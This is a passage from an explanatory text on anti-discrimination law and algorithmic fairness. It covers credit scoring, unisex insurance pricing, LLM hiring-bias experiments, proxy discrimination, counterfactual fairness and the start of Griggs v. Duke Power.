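The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and a federal rule, Regulation B, sets out what they may consider in a credit decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders, with limited exceptions, from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Lenders also may not consider that an applicant declined to state these characteristics.

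Age gets a different rule. A lender may use it as a predictive variable in a credit-scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which roughly means that the lender built it from data on past applicants and keeps checking that it works. But the system may not count an applicant's age against them if they are 62 or older. The Bureau's commentary makes this precise: if the system gives points for age, older applicants must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. As a formula,

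*f*(*x*, *a*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *b*) whenever *a* ≥ 62 and *b* < 62,

where *f* is the score and *a* and *b* are ages. Here is a hypothetical scorecard.

| Age | Points that best fit the data | Points under Regulation B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18–29 | 10 | 10 |
| 30–44 | 22 | 22 |
| 45–61 | 30 | 30 |
| 62 and over | 24 | at least 30 |

If the pass mark is 200, a 68-year-old with 172 points from everything except age would score 196 on the data alone and be refused. With the extra points she scores 202 and gets the loan. In a scorecard that adds up points, this rule is a *sign constraint*, meaning that the points for being 62 or over minus the points for the best younger band cannot be negative.

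A learned model may combine age with other inputs, so that being 68 helps homeowners and hurts tenants. The inequality has to hold for the tenants too, so a favourable average is not enough. The lender can check by scoring each older applicant again at every younger age. If any of those scores is higher than the applicant's own, the model breaks the rule. Collier ran the same kind of test at St George's, but the lender looks for a difference in only one direction.

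Regulation B gives young people no such protection. In the example, a 25-year-old loses 20 points for being young, which the regulation allows. It also allows a lender to favour applicants aged 62 and over because of their age.

A lender may use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The second does not count as scoring age, because it applies the same terms to a 68-year-old as to a 35-year-old. If the lender makes a scorecard for a narrower age range that includes the elderly, it is scoring age and must make sure that the scorecard does not disadvantage older people as a class.

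The law restricts a loan officer's use of age more than a validated model's. An officer may not refuse someone for being 60, and may consider age only in relation to the facts of the particular application. In the Bureau's example, an elderly applicant wants a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down. If the loan term exceeds the applicant's life expectancy and selling the home might not cover the debt, the officer may ask for a larger down payment or a shorter term.

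Regulation B bans a kind of inference as well as particular inputs. A lender may not use statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children and lose income as a result, even if the statistics are accurate. The lender must also assess income from part-time work using the applicant's own circumstances, not figures for part-time workers as a group.

### Test-Achats: one price for men and women

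In 2004 the EU adopted a directive requiring insurers to charge men and women the same under new contracts, but it let member states opt out where accurate data showed sex to be "a determining factor" in the risk. Belgium used the opt-out for life insurance. Test-Achats, a consumer organisation, and two men challenged the Belgian law. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, the men had to pay more for life insurance than women of the same age.

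Every government and EU institution that took part in the case defended the opt-out. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General, whose role was to advise the judges before they ruled, recommended striking it down. Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, accepted that insurers have to group customers because nobody can predict one person's claims, but she thought some groupings were unacceptable. She considered it plainly wrong for a health insurer to price the risk of skin cancer by skin colour, and she saw no reason for EU law to protect people less against sex discrimination than against race discrimination. She added that life expectancy also depends on work, diet, drinking and exercise. Insurers used sex because it is easier to record, and in her view convenience did not justify it.

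Kokott's point about diet and work shows only that sex is not the sole cause of the difference in life expectancy. But an insurer needs only a correlation, and she did not show that the correlation would disappear if insurers knew everything else. She also wrote that direct sex discrimination is permissible only if someone can establish "with certainty" that a relevant difference exists, a test hardly any statistical predictor could pass. Her comparison with race supports her conclusion better because it does not depend on the statistics being weak.

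The judges agreed with Kokott's result but gave a narrower reason. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the European Court of Justice reasoned that the directive's purpose was equal prices, so the EU had already accepted that men and women were in comparable situations. An opt-out with no end date could defeat that purpose indefinitely, so the court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. It did not hold that accurate statistics can never justify pricing by sex. According to Kokott, the EU could have left insurance out of the directive altogether.

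The evidence on what happened to premiums is poor. Before the judgment, a research paper for the Association of British Insurers, ABI (2010), forecast that a ban would raise car premiums by almost 25 percent for women under 25 and cut them by 10 percent for men of that age. In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) studied nearly 38,000 policies that a German car insurer had in force in 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. The difference was small between ages 26 and 65, but women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. A ban should therefore lower premiums for young men and old women.

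Aseervatham and colleagues then removed sex from their model of the insurer's prices and refitted it. The new model explained the prices almost as well, with a loss of less than 1 percent. One reason is that sex mattered little at most ages. Another is that other inputs partly replaced it, especially for young drivers. Among 21-to-25-year-olds, the men's cars had an average engine power of 78 kilowatts and the women's 59. The prices were charged before the ban, so these results show what an insurer could do without establishing how insurers actually responded.

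Figures from after the ban conflict. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) reports an analysis by GoCompare, a price-comparison website, of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall and by £59 for women. Only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) reported a four-fold rise in men's premiums since the ruling. A rise that large is hard to believe. The figure would make more sense as a rise in the gap between what men and women pay, which would also fit the headline.

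The forecast and the GoCompare figures measure different things. The forecast changed only the pricing rule, while GoCompare compared prices over a year in which premiums were falling for other reasons as well. Young women's premiums might have fallen much further without the ban. Testing this would require a comparison group of similar drivers whom the ban did not affect, and neither source has one.

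Researchers could study the effect of a ban on pricing by sex in German health insurance, because private insurers had priced by sex before the ban and the public system never had. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018) finds that after the ban, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. Women have higher health costs on average, so private insurers lost some of their advantage in attracting customers with lower costs. When a law stops insurers from pricing by a characteristic, some customers respond to the new prices, which changes who shares the costs.

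### The Finnish credit score

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. When he asked for the reason, it turned out that the company gave applicants points based on how common bad credit records were in different groups of the population. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, the score used sex, first language, age and place of residence, and the company did not ask about his income or finances.

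Women got more points than men, and Swedish speakers got more than Finnish speakers. The evidence before Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal showed that the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. This meets the but-for test exactly, because changing *a* from male to female while keeping *x* the same changes *d* from 0 to 1. Few refused applicants can prove this, because few can find out how a lender's score works.

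The test is harder to apply when several characteristics count together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an applicant scores 51 points. Being a woman would add 8, speaking Swedish 7, being older 6 and living in a city 8. If the pass mark is 58, changing either his sex or his language alone gets him the credit. If the pass mark is 62, no single change is enough, but changing both his sex and his language would give him 66 points and he would pass. Someone who changed one characteristic at a time would wrongly conclude that neither sex nor language mattered.

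The tribunal avoided this problem by looking at the characteristics together as well as separately. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct *multiple discrimination*, or discrimination on several grounds at once. In March 2018 it prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, to be paid if the company continued. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, who had brought the case, told Equinet that it shows anybody can suffer discrimination. A ban on direct discrimination covers the man even though he belonged to the linguistic majority and to the sex that anti-discrimination law less often protects in practice.

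Svea Ekonomi argued that it had an acceptable aim and pursued it proportionately. The tribunal accepted the aim, since lenders are entitled to make a profit and the law expects them to check creditworthiness, but it rejected the method. EU law already prohibited the use of sex. Using language sorted people along ethnic lines, and the company had no evidence that where people lived showed whether they could repay. The tribunal was more open to the use of age, which might be relevant for young people with a short credit history.

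The tribunal also said that assessing creditworthiness means looking at a person's own credit history, income and assets, and not judging them solely by a model of how other people behave. Read literally, this could rule out every credit score, since even a missed payment predicts default only because of how other borrowers behaved. The word "solely" allows a narrower reading. A company that also used income, debts and payment history would have come much closer to an individual assessment, but it still could not lawfully have given men fewer points.

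Sargeant and Magnusson also treat the differences in score between groups as a sign of *estimation error*, the gap between the probability a model predicts and the true one. The decision supports this conclusion less well. They argue that sex should not be part of the true model of default because the law bans its use, but that ban does not show that men and women repay equally often. By their own account of the law, direct discrimination is unlawful even when the difference is real, so the man's case did not depend on an error in the statistics.

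### When the model reads the whole CV

Svea Ekonomi could easily have deleted sex from its scorecard. An employer that gives CVs to a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write, has no such column to delete. Each CV contains the applicant's name and may mention a women's football team, a historically Black college or the year of a first degree. Software can remove names and pronouns, but the employer may want the model to read the other details that suggest sex, race or age.

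Researchers can still run the but-for test by changing the name on a CV and nothing else. Many language models can give different answers to the same question, however, so one changed decision proves little. Suppose a model invites an applicant to interview 60 percent of the time under one name and 55 percent of the time under another. If a researcher tries each name once, the first name alone will get an interview in 27 percent of such trials and the second name alone in 22 percent. It takes many repetitions to tell these apart. What the researcher has to compare is probabilities:

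P(*d* = 1 | *x*, *a*) = P(*d* = 1 | *x*, *a*′).

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. For an employer with a fixed cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

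Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's, and he swapped the names so that each CV appeared with both. Across 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When they rated the CVs one at a time, the preference for women almost vanished. A forced choice between two similar candidates turns even a slight preference into a decision, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how an employer uses the model.

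Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open-weight models. They found that simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, less detailed tests but failed when the prompts included realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

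All three experiments found a preference for women. On race, An and colleagues found Black men at a disadvantage, while Karvonen and Marks found Black candidates ahead. These two experiments used different models and tasks. In one the model gave a score, and in the other it made a decision about an interview in a realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks showed that the setting alone can create a gap, so the conflict is not very surprising. Companies have also released many newer models since these experiments. An employer therefore can't rely on a published result and has to test the model with its own instructions and the kind of CV it receives.

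Karvonen and Marks did find a correction that worked reliably. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that vary with race and sex, and shifted them to a neutral value while the model was reading. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, and the models did their other work about as well as before. They also found that models pick up race and sex from clues such as an applicant's college, so this correction comes closer to blindness than deleting names does. But it requires access to a model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not usually have.

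A name can suggest class or age as well as race, so a difference in how a model treats names is not always due to race alone. With that reservation, a preference for women or for Black applicants is direct discrimination against the others, just as the reverse would be. A British claimant would have to show that the characteristic was the reason for the model's answer. An American claimant may also face the argument that the employer never meant the name to matter.

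Evidence from real applications can point the other way without contradicting this. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The platform recommended Black and Asian applicants less often, and equal rates would have advanced about 40,000 more of their applications. Real applicants differ in much more than their names, so a system that ignores names can still recommend fewer Black applicants if it rewards something fewer of them have. A name-swap experiment, which changes only the name, would not detect this.

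## Proxies: when other inputs stand in for the characteristic

A model that is not given a protected characteristic can still produce scores that depend on it, because other inputs often carry information about it. An input that can stand in for the characteristic is a *proxy*. If race or sex would have helped to predict the outcome but is left out, some of the weight it would have had moves to inputs correlated with it, even if nobody intends this or knows about it.

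### How a postcode picks up the effect of a group

Suppose that an applicant's risk of default is

0.10 + 0.10*z* + 0.20*a*,

where *z* is 1 for people who live in a flagged postcode and 0 for everyone else, and *a* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. The groups are equally large, but 80 percent of group 1 live in the flagged postcode and only 20 percent of group 0 do.

A blind model receives the postcode and nothing else. Of the applicants from the flagged postcode, 80 percent belong to group 1, so their average risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36. Elsewhere only 20 percent belong to group 1, and the average is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.14. The model predicts both averages correctly. But living in the flagged postcode now seems to add 0.22 to a person's risk, when it really adds 0.10. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*, and its size follows from a short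 formula:

apparent effect of *z* = 0.10 + 0.20 × [P(*a* = 1 | *z* = 1) − P(*a* = 1 | *z* = 0)] = 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.22.

The term in square brackets measures how much a postcode reveals about a person's group. If both groups were spread evenly across postcodes, the term would be zero, and blindness would keep the group from affecting predictions, as people expect. With many inputs, the model may be able to infer the group almost exactly, and its predictions would then be nearly the same as those of a model that uses the group openly.

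The blind model also disadvantages some members of group 0. A member of group 0 who lives in the flagged postcode has a risk of 0.20, but the model predicts 0.36. A member of group 1 who lives elsewhere has a risk of 0.30, but the model predicts 0.14.

The effect also appears in real prices. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study of one motor insurance portfolio. Standard pricing models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

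### Averaging the characteristic out

The obvious response is to delete the postcode as well, but that throws away its genuine 0.10. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, use essentially the same procedure and work out its mathematics. The lender first fits the model with *a* as an input, so that the postcode gets only the weight it deserves. To score a new applicant, it ignores that person's own group and averages over the mix of groups in the whole population:

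*h*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*, *a*) · P(*a*),

where the sum runs over the groups. A blind model in effect takes an average too, but it weights the groups by P(*a* | *x*), their shares among people with the same inputs. The remedy consists entirely of replacing P(*a* | *x*) with P(*a*).

In the example, each group gets a weight of one half, so the prediction becomes 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 for the flagged postcode and 0.20 everywhere else.

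| Applicant | Share of applicants | Actual risk | Blind model | After averaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group 1, flagged postcode | 40% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 10% | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Group 0, flagged postcode | 10% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 40% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data in which women claim more than men and also smoke more. Women are 85 percent of the smokers but 30 percent of the non-smokers. An insurer that ignores sex expects 0.229 claims per smoker. That figure is high partly because most smokers are women, so averaging lowers it to 0.200. Women's share of the total cost falls from 47.8 to 45.7 percent. If women smoked less than men, an insurer that ignored sex would underestimate the harm of smoking, since men's lower claims would hide some of it, and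 averaging would make smokers pay more.

A lender that has stayed blind by never recording anyone's group cannot use this method, because it lacks the data to fit *f*(*x*, *a*). *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) develops a version for insurers that hold this information only in a form altered to protect privacy, but someone still has to collect it. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) extends the general approach to several protected characteristics at once, which increases the amount of sensitive data an insurer needs.

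Averaging does not make the groups equal. In the example, the average prediction is 0.28 for group 1 and 0.22 for group 0. The gap is smaller than the blind model's, which predicted 0.32 and 0.18, but it remains because group 1 more often lives where the risk is higher. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that a price with no proxy effect can fail all three of the most popular statistical tests of equality between groups. Someone who objects to the remaining gap of 0.06 is objecting to the unequal result and needs a different argument.

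Averaging also makes predictions less accurate. Of every 100 borrowers in the flagged postcode, 36 will default, but the lender plans for only 30. It makes up the loss by overcharging borrowers elsewhere, and a rival that stays blind can offer them a better price. In the smoking example, the new premiums cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues correct the shortfall by giving women a weight of 48.3 percent in the average instead of their true share of 44.8 percent.

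The procedure also fails when a value of an input occurs in only one group. An insurer that uses education as an input may find "girls' college" among the answers. It has no data on men who attended one, so it cannot take the average. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that it may have to drop the input. Such inputs are also the most likely to count in law as the characteristic itself.

### Which proxies the law treats as the characteristic

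If using a proxy amounts to using the characteristic, it is direct discrimination and the decision-maker has few defences. Otherwise a claimant has to rely on the rules about unequal results, which let the decision-maker offer a justification.

The easiest case is a proxy that someone chose deliberately. American lenders and other firms practised *redlining*, refusing to serve neighbourhoods they considered risky because of the residents' race. A firm that excludes a neighbourhood for that reason intends to discriminate, and US law treats this as disparate treatment even if the firm's rules never mention race. In a learned model, usually nobody chooses the proxies. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, report that most scholars have therefore assumed that deleting the characteristic from the model's inputs is enough to avoid disparate treatment.

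European law goes further because it does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. (The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of pregnancy in 1976, and Congress overrode that decision in 1978.) By similar reasoning, a credit score that rewards marriage discriminates directly against gay applicants in a country that does not let same-sex couples marry.

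It is unclear how close the link must be. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it, and at the Eastleigh pool only men aged 60 to 64 lost out. The Court of Justice seems to accept less. In *WABE* (2021) it decided that an employer may ban all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief without discriminating directly, because anyone may hold a belief. But it said that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. The correspondence there is not exact, since some people wear large signs for political reasons.

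Weerts and colleagues distinguish *proxy capacity*, how well an input reveals the characteristic, from *proxy use*, how far the model relies on that input to someone's disadvantage. A photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a model that processes photographs may not use that information. They argue that direct discrimination requires an inextricable link between the input and the characteristic, and that the model's use of the input must significantly influence the outcome.

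In a trial of the capacity test on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, the variable for a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (interchangeable). Yet nearly everyone recorded as "husband" was male and nearly everyone recorded as "wife" was female, so a developer who looked only at the overall score could miss two values that reveal sex. The test can also produce false alarms. All 23 people from Laos in the data were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a small sample, and the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

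Several inputs together can reveal a protected characteristic that none of them reveals alone. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance reveals little about a young applicant's sex, but anyone above a certain age who attended must be a man. A learned model can contain thousands of such combinations, and no court has said how many inputs it would consider together.

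The remaining proxies are only correlated with the characteristic. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, divide these by why they predict the outcome. Suppose a health insurer cannot use genetic tests and finds that members of a Huntington's disease support group cost more. Membership predicts costs only because it reveals the gene. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, an employer scores applicants' vocabulary. Education affects both vocabulary and how religious people are, so the scores may disadvantage religious applicants, but their predictive power doesn't come from religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call only the insurer's practice proxy discrimination.

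The postcode in the lending example is partly a proxy. Of its apparent effect of 0.22, 0.10 is its own and 0.12 comes from group membership. A court that has to decide whether it is a proxy, yes or no, will misdescribe it either way, whereas averaging removes exactly the 0.12. Prince and Schwarcz suggest, among other remedies, requiring models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted inputs, which averaging tries to do. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could instead cap how much proxy power a model may have, once courts and developers have more experience of measuring it.

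### Bias that a model inherits from people

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth challenge the broad consensus that the law should treat biased algorithms mainly as indirect discrimination. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), Kelly-Lyth restates the argument as it applies to European employment law. Part of the argument concerns criteria that are inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, such as having attended a girls' school. If a clerk deducted five points from everyone who had attended one, the employer would be liable whatever the clerk was thinking, so it should be equally liable if a model makes the deduction.

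The more ambitious part of the argument concerns the training data. In British law, direct discrimination includes decisions that a characteristic influenced without the decision-maker realising it. Suppose biased managers hired mostly men, and a model fitted to their decisions rates applicants higher for whatever those men had in common. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors think the law should treat this as equivalent to unconscious bias. If it did, the employer could not defend the model by showing that it predicts well. A model fitted to the St George's panel's grades, with sex and ethnicity removed, would be a clear example of this kind of bias.

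One objection is that direct discrimination needs someone who treats the characteristic as a reason. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define it as treating someone adversely while regarding their characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A model doesn't regard anything as a reason, and an employer that doesn't know what its model has learned doesn't regard the characteristic as one. But this definition seems hard to reconcile with the Eastleigh case, in which the council cared about pension age, not sex. British courts could not easily adopt it for algorithms alone.

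A harder objection to answer is that nobody may be able to tell inherited bias from a real difference. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that predicts high sales from slow speech and active verbs. This way of speaking may help customers understand the product. Or customers may prefer men, and men may speak this way more often, in which case the model is really predicting sex. Kelly-Lyth thinks that using the model for promotions could be direct discrimination in the second case, because EU law does not let employers defer to customers' prejudices. The sales records could look the same in both cases, but the employer could try to justify the model in the first and would have almost no defence in the second.

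A claimant also has to show that the characteristic was a reason for the decision and not just part of the background. A British tribunal rejected the claim of a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She said he would not have dismissed her had she been a man, but the tribunal found that he dismissed her because of the breakup. An employer could similarly argue that its managers' past prejudices are only part of its model's history.

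The argument is convincing for inputs such as the name of a girls' school. For inherited bias, it works best when the model was fitted to predict past decisions, as at St George's, because those decisions are then its only standard of merit. It is weaker when the model predicts sales or repayment.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on how the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in handling childcare benefits, which about 583,000 households were receiving at the time of the investigation. The benefits office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have erased in January 2014, according to the trade publication Computable. It also used nationality in a model that classified applications by risk, from March 2016 to October 2018, and in its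 search for organised fraud, from 2013 to June 2019.

The authority found all three practices unlawful and the last two also discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax administration, €2.75 million.

The case is hard for any theory of proxies because nationality was relevant. A parent had to be Dutch or have a valid residence permit to qualify for the benefit. But checking whether someone qualifies is different from treating their nationality as a sign of risk. The authority concluded that the model did not need nationality, because the office could have used less intrusive information.

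It is also unclear what nationality was a proxy for. Nationality correlates with ethnic origin, but the EU's race equality directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality as such, and *Jyske Finans* makes it hard to treat the two as inseparable. The authority said it had found discrimination, but not racial discrimination or ethnic profiling. It was applying data protection law, which requires personal data to be used fairly and only where necessary, so it did not have to decide whether the model discriminated directly or indirectly on grounds of race.

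A later case about Danish housing may make it easier to call such a category ethnic. Danish law requires the share of public family housing to fall in certain areas, identified partly by whether "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years. In effect, legislators drew a flagged postcode by looking at *a*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) sets out when such a law may discriminate by ethnic origin. The court left the final assessment to the Danish courts, according to Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark*. Its Advocate General had gone further. According to *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, she considered the category ethnic even though it covers more than a hundred nationalities. On that view, the breadth of "not Dutch" doesn't prevent it from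 being an ethnic category either.

### Following the causes

Correlation alone does not show how a characteristic comes to affect a score. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore define fairness in terms of causes. A score is *counterfactually fair* to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The but-for tests in the previous section changed *a* and held every other input still. Here the change also runs through everything that group membership affects, such as schooling or address. Let *u* stand for facts about a person that their group did not cause, and *s*ₐ(*u*) for the score that a person with those facts would get as a member of group *a*. The definition requires that

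P( *s*ₐ(*u*) = *k* | *x*, *a* ) = P( *s*ₐ′(*u*) = *k* | *x*, *a* )

for every score *k* and every other group *a*′.

The analyst estimates *u* from what is known about the person, changes the group, and recalculates everything that depends on the group. In the lending example, suppose that segregated housing affects where people live. Suppose also that each person has a number *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and that members of group 0 live in the flagged postcode if *u* is below 0.2 and members of group 1 if it is below 0.8. An applicant from group 1 who lives there must have a *u* below 0.8. If she had belonged to group 0, she would live there only if her *u* were below 0.2, which has a 25 percent chance. There is therefore a 75 percent chance that she would live elsewhere and her averaged score would be 0.20 instead of 0.30. Averaging gives the postcode its proper weight,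 but the score is not counterfactually fair, because the postcode is partly a result of her group.

The surest way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the characteristic does not affect. In this example the characteristic affects every input, so everyone would get the same prediction, 0.25.

Sometimes the definition calls for using the characteristic. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers like red cars, and that members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus one point if they belong to that race. An insurer that knows only what cars people drive will unfairly overcharge members of that race. If it also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the point and set a fair price based on aggression, which is all that matters for accidents.

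Many people will find it too strict to block every influence. *Path-specific* versions of the definition let the decision-maker accept some causal routes and block others. A college might allow race to affect admissions through applicants' preparation, which matters for study, but not through their access to coaching for the entrance test. *Counterfactual fairness*, a later article that shares the title of the 2017 paper, applies the idea to a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm. The company used a simulation to avoid marking riders down for absences caused by accidents at work or faults in the app, but it made no such allowance for some other causes. The court concluded that the company ignored those causes by choice, not because of a technical limitation.

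Choosing which paths to allow does not determine how much weight an input should get, so a lender concerned about both has to correct the weight as well. If the lender allows the path through the postcode, both its blind model and the averaged one pass the test, because both respond to group membership only through the postcode. The test does not detect that the blind model has more than doubled the postcode's effect.

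Some critics have said that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The two differ if, for instance, a lender approves members of group 0 whose *u* is below 0.5 and members of group 1 whose *u* is above it. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50 percent, but every applicant would get the opposite decision in the other group.

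### Can anyone change a person's race and nothing else?

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that an analyst cannot change a person's race or sex and hold everything else about them fixed. To say what would have happened to a Black applicant had she been white, the analyst has to decide whether she keeps her parents, her neighbourhood and her school. If she keeps them all, the comparison leaves out much of what being Black in a segregated city consists of, but if she loses them, it may no longer be about her. On this view, a diagram with an arrow from "race" to "postcode" shows the two as separate, even though where people live is part of what makes race what it is.

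Kusner and colleagues come close to the problem when they say that the analyst should also protect a mother's race if it affects her child's. The imagined change then has to begin at least a generation before the applicant was born, and nobody has data on what would have followed.

A common reply is to ask a narrower question. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers can sometimes study the effect of changing how a decision-maker perceives race, as experiments that swap the names on CVs do. This question is clear, but it leaves out indirect routes by which race can affect a decision, such as postcode.

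The other reply is that everyone makes causal assumptions and it is better to write them down. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models as a way to make such assumptions explicit, and warns that a notion of fairness that conflicts with the real causes can lead to bad outcomes. Weerts and colleagues point out that courts routinely imagine how they would expect an employer to have treated someone else in the claimant's place. These are good reasons to draw the diagram, but they do not show that a lender can estimate the number on each arrow. In the example above, *u* came from an assumption that no lender could check.

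### What the constraint can cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that the constraint could have consequences its supporters would not want, even if the causes were fully known. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only race and a test score. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities and so scores lower on average. The college wants to admit students who will graduate, and it also wants more students from that group. If it must satisfy counterfactual fairness, or a path-specific version that blocks the effect of race through opportunities and the test, its best option is a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance.

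To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Under the constraint, her chance must equal the average of the chances attached to all the scores she might have had in the other group. An average can equal the highest possible value only if every number in it is that high. So if she might have had any score, everyone in the other group must have the same chance as she does. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in her own group that chance too.

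A college that values both graduates and diversity can do better than a lottery. Suppose it admits as many people from each group as the lottery would, but picks the highest scorers within each. It gets the same mix of students and more graduates, and it can give up a little of that gain to admit more people from the disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, there is an alternative of this kind that everyone who values both graduates and diversity would prefer to the path-specific policies. Low scorers do better under the lottery, so not every applicant loses from the path-specific constraint. But the constraint can leave the group it was meant to protect with fewer places and fewer degrees.

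The lottery result depends on how race affects scores. If belonging to one group lowered every applicant's score by exactly 10 points, the college could satisfy the constraint with a cut-off 10 points lower for that group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think effects this uniform are rare. Some versions of path-specific fairness require equality only on average across broader sets of applicants. These versions do not force a lottery, but some alternative policy is usually still better.

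The better alternatives generally use different cut-offs for different groups, so an institution that may not take race into account cannot adopt them. The theorem also covers only people who judge a policy by its graduates and its diversity. Someone else might want to block that path because they think it disrespectful to let a student's chances depend on coaching that her race put out of reach. That objection is about neither graduates nor diversity, so it would remain even if the policy produced more degrees.

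## Indirect discrimination: a neutral rule with unequal results

A claim of direct discrimination, even one that depends on a proxy, is about why someone was treated worse. In a claim of *indirect discrimination*, which US lawyers call *disparate impact*, the claimant starts by showing that a neutral rule has unequal results, and does not have to show that a person or model relied on race or sex. The idea entered American law through a dispute over jobs at a power station.

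### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly kept its Black employees in a single department, Labor. According to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, a summary of the case, the best-paid worker there earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for the other departments. In July 1965, on the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees joining those departments, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Existing employees without a diploma could soon transfer by passing similar tests.

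Neither requirement mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, 58 percent of white candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two at issue here, compared with 6 percent of Black candidates.

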